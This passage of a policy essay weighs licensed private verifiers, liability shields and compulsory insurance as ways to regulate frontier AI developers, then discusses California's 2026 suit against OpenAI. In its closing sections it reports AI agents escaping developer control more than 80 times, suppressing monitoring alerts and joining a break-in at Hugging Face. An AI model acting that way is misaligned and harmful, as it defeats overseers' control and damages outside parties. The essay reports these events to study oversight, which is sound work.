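The idea behind IVOs comes largely from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), they proposed that governments set outcomes and license private regulators that can show how they would achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and governments would monitor them and cancel the licences of those that failed.

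There is a good argument for leaving technical judgments to licensed verifiers. Legislators write technical rules slowly, AI quickly makes those rules obsolete, and governments struggle to match the salaries of people who understand the technology. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons. The act licenses verifiers to judge whether each developer's framework is adequate instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which also sponsored SB 813, praises the act as a way to build a competitive market.

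In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that developers who volunteer for certification by a licensed private body be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This protection gives developers a reason to sign up, which SB 813 leaves unclear. Ball's supporters can also argue that lawsuits are a poor way to set standards for a technology few judges understand, and that liability for catastrophes is so uncertain that exchanging it for certification sacrifices little safety.

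The second point is somewhat persuasive, since a developer already expects to pay only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe. But the shield would also cover smaller harms, such as a fraud or a hack that costs $50 million, where the developer could pay in full and liability works well. Losing the pressure to prevent those harms would be a real drawback, as it was in the last row of the earlier illustration. A shield limited to developers that went beyond the licensed standard, or to damages above a certain amount, would preserve more of that pressure.

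The main objection to all of these schemes is that developers would choose the most lenient verifier, and stricter verifiers would have to relax their standards or lose business. Utah legislators already worry about companies selecting and paying their own auditors, according to Keith.

Clark and Hadfield propose that the government license verifiers and revoke the licence of any with poor outcomes, so that none could survive by selling approvals. This works for common failures, but catastrophes are too rare to expose a lenient verifier. Suppose each of a strict verifier's five clients has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each of a lenient verifier's five clients has a 0.2% chance. After ten years, the strict verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90% chance. A regulator that waited for catastrophes would therefore learn almost nothing about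 which verifier was stricter.

The government therefore has to check the work itself. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. These assessments could work like Gujarat's backchecks if officials chose cases at random and used a different verifier. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, to report each year on whether the IVOs were independent of the industry. But it sets no minimum term for an IVO's engagement, so a developer could drop an IVO for being strict.

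A regulator could settle much of this argument by randomly assigning IVOs to some developers and letting the others choose their own. If the assigned IVOs reported more serious problems, as Gujarat's assigned auditors did, the objection would be right and assignment should become the rule. The comparison would be rough with only about five leading developers, though each could have some risks assessed by an assigned IVO and others by one it chose.

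### Making the assessor pay for its mistakes

An insurer has a stronger reason to be honest about risk, because it loses money when it is wrong. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed compulsory liability insurance for developers in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The insurer would send its own assessors or hire an outside evaluator before setting the premium, and would charge less to developers with better safeguards.

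Insurance would change the effect of shopping around. A developer that finds a lenient IVO gets a false assurance, and the IVO loses no money by giving it. If the developer shops for the cheapest insurance instead, an insurer that underestimates the danger will charge too little and have to pay the claims. The developer also pays the premium now, even if it thinks an accident is unlikely. Insurance can therefore correct a developer's optimism as well as its indifference, provided the insurer estimates the risk better than the developer does.

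An insurer would probably still need good evaluators, because developers' track records are too short to show how large the risk is. Five developers each working for four years without a catastrophe would provide only 20 developer-years of data. Even if each developer had a yearly risk of almost 14%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of a clean record. Such a record is therefore consistent with any risk from zero to a level no society would accept. An insurer would have to rely on dangerous-capability evaluations and reviews of safeguards instead. The evaluators would also need good access to the developer, since Shavell found that compulsory insurance can backfire when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are.

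A harder problem is that an insurer may cover only a small part of the damage. It might offer $10 billion of cover against a catastrophe that could cost $1 trillion. If better safeguards cut the yearly chance of that catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, they would save the public an expected $500 million a year and the insurer $5 million. The insurer would pay for an inspection that cost $1 million but refuse one that cost $10 million. It has no more reason than the developer to prevent harm beyond the amount it has promised to pay. Insurers can also go bankrupt. They rely on most customers having no claims in any given year, but a flaw shared by several developers' models could bring all the claims at once.

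Nuclear power shows both the use and the limits of insurance against such risks. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators have to buy about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Liability is capped there, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage. Insurers inspect the plants, which has some effect on safety, but they cover only the first $500 million or so of an accident. Because the operators share the cost above that, each also has a reason to care about the others' safety. Friedman's proposal for AI developers, which would make the others pay what one of them could not, relies on the same incentive.

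Insurance is more promising for accidents that are already happening, such as models breaking into other companies' systems during tests. These happen often enough to give insurers data, and the losses are small enough for insurers to pay. A law could require insurance against them and let insurers demand closed test environments, working monitors and outside checks, while a regulator handled decisions about models that might cause a catastrophe. Shavell's argument for using both liability and regulation leads to much the same division. The case for insurance alone would be stronger if insurers sold large policies for catastrophic AI risk at prices that varied with evaluators' findings.

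### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July break-in at Hugging Face and the company's wider testing practices. He brought the case under existing law, without waiting for a catastrophe. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its conduct was a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful to a community or a large number of people.

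California wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and any profits OpenAI made from the misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of about 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to about $200,000 per defendant. The court order and the loss of profits are a much bigger threat. They would also apply to risky testing before it had led to a catastrophe. The suit therefore partly addresses the problem that no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

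Bonta's office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI answered that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

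Most of the evidence described in news reports came from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also cites the company's October disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a research report in which it found more capable models harder to supervise. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents joined the attack, which matches the number METR and Redwood Research published in August, but the coverage does not establish that the state relied on their report. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) claims that the state contrasts the 80 incidents with the smaller number outside researchers had identified. Pravda.ru is a poor source, so this detail needs to be checked against the 31-page complaint.

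OpenAI has used outside findings most clearly in its defence. Its spokesman listed the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps it had taken since the attack. If the court accepts publication as evidence of care, developers will have another reason to invite evaluators in after an accident. But the state is also using OpenAI's own disclosures against it, and Ramakrishnan feared that this would discourage developers from looking for dangers.

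The effect will depend on what the court punishes. An order based on poor isolation and monitoring would give other developers reason to improve theirs, whether or not they had recorded any incidents. If OpenAI fared worse mainly because it had counted and reported its incidents, rivals' lawyers might advise them to record fewer. The court could reduce this risk by crediting prompt disclosure and treating missing records as a sign of carelessness. Legislators could do more by requiring incident reports, since developers would then gain much less by not tracking incidents.
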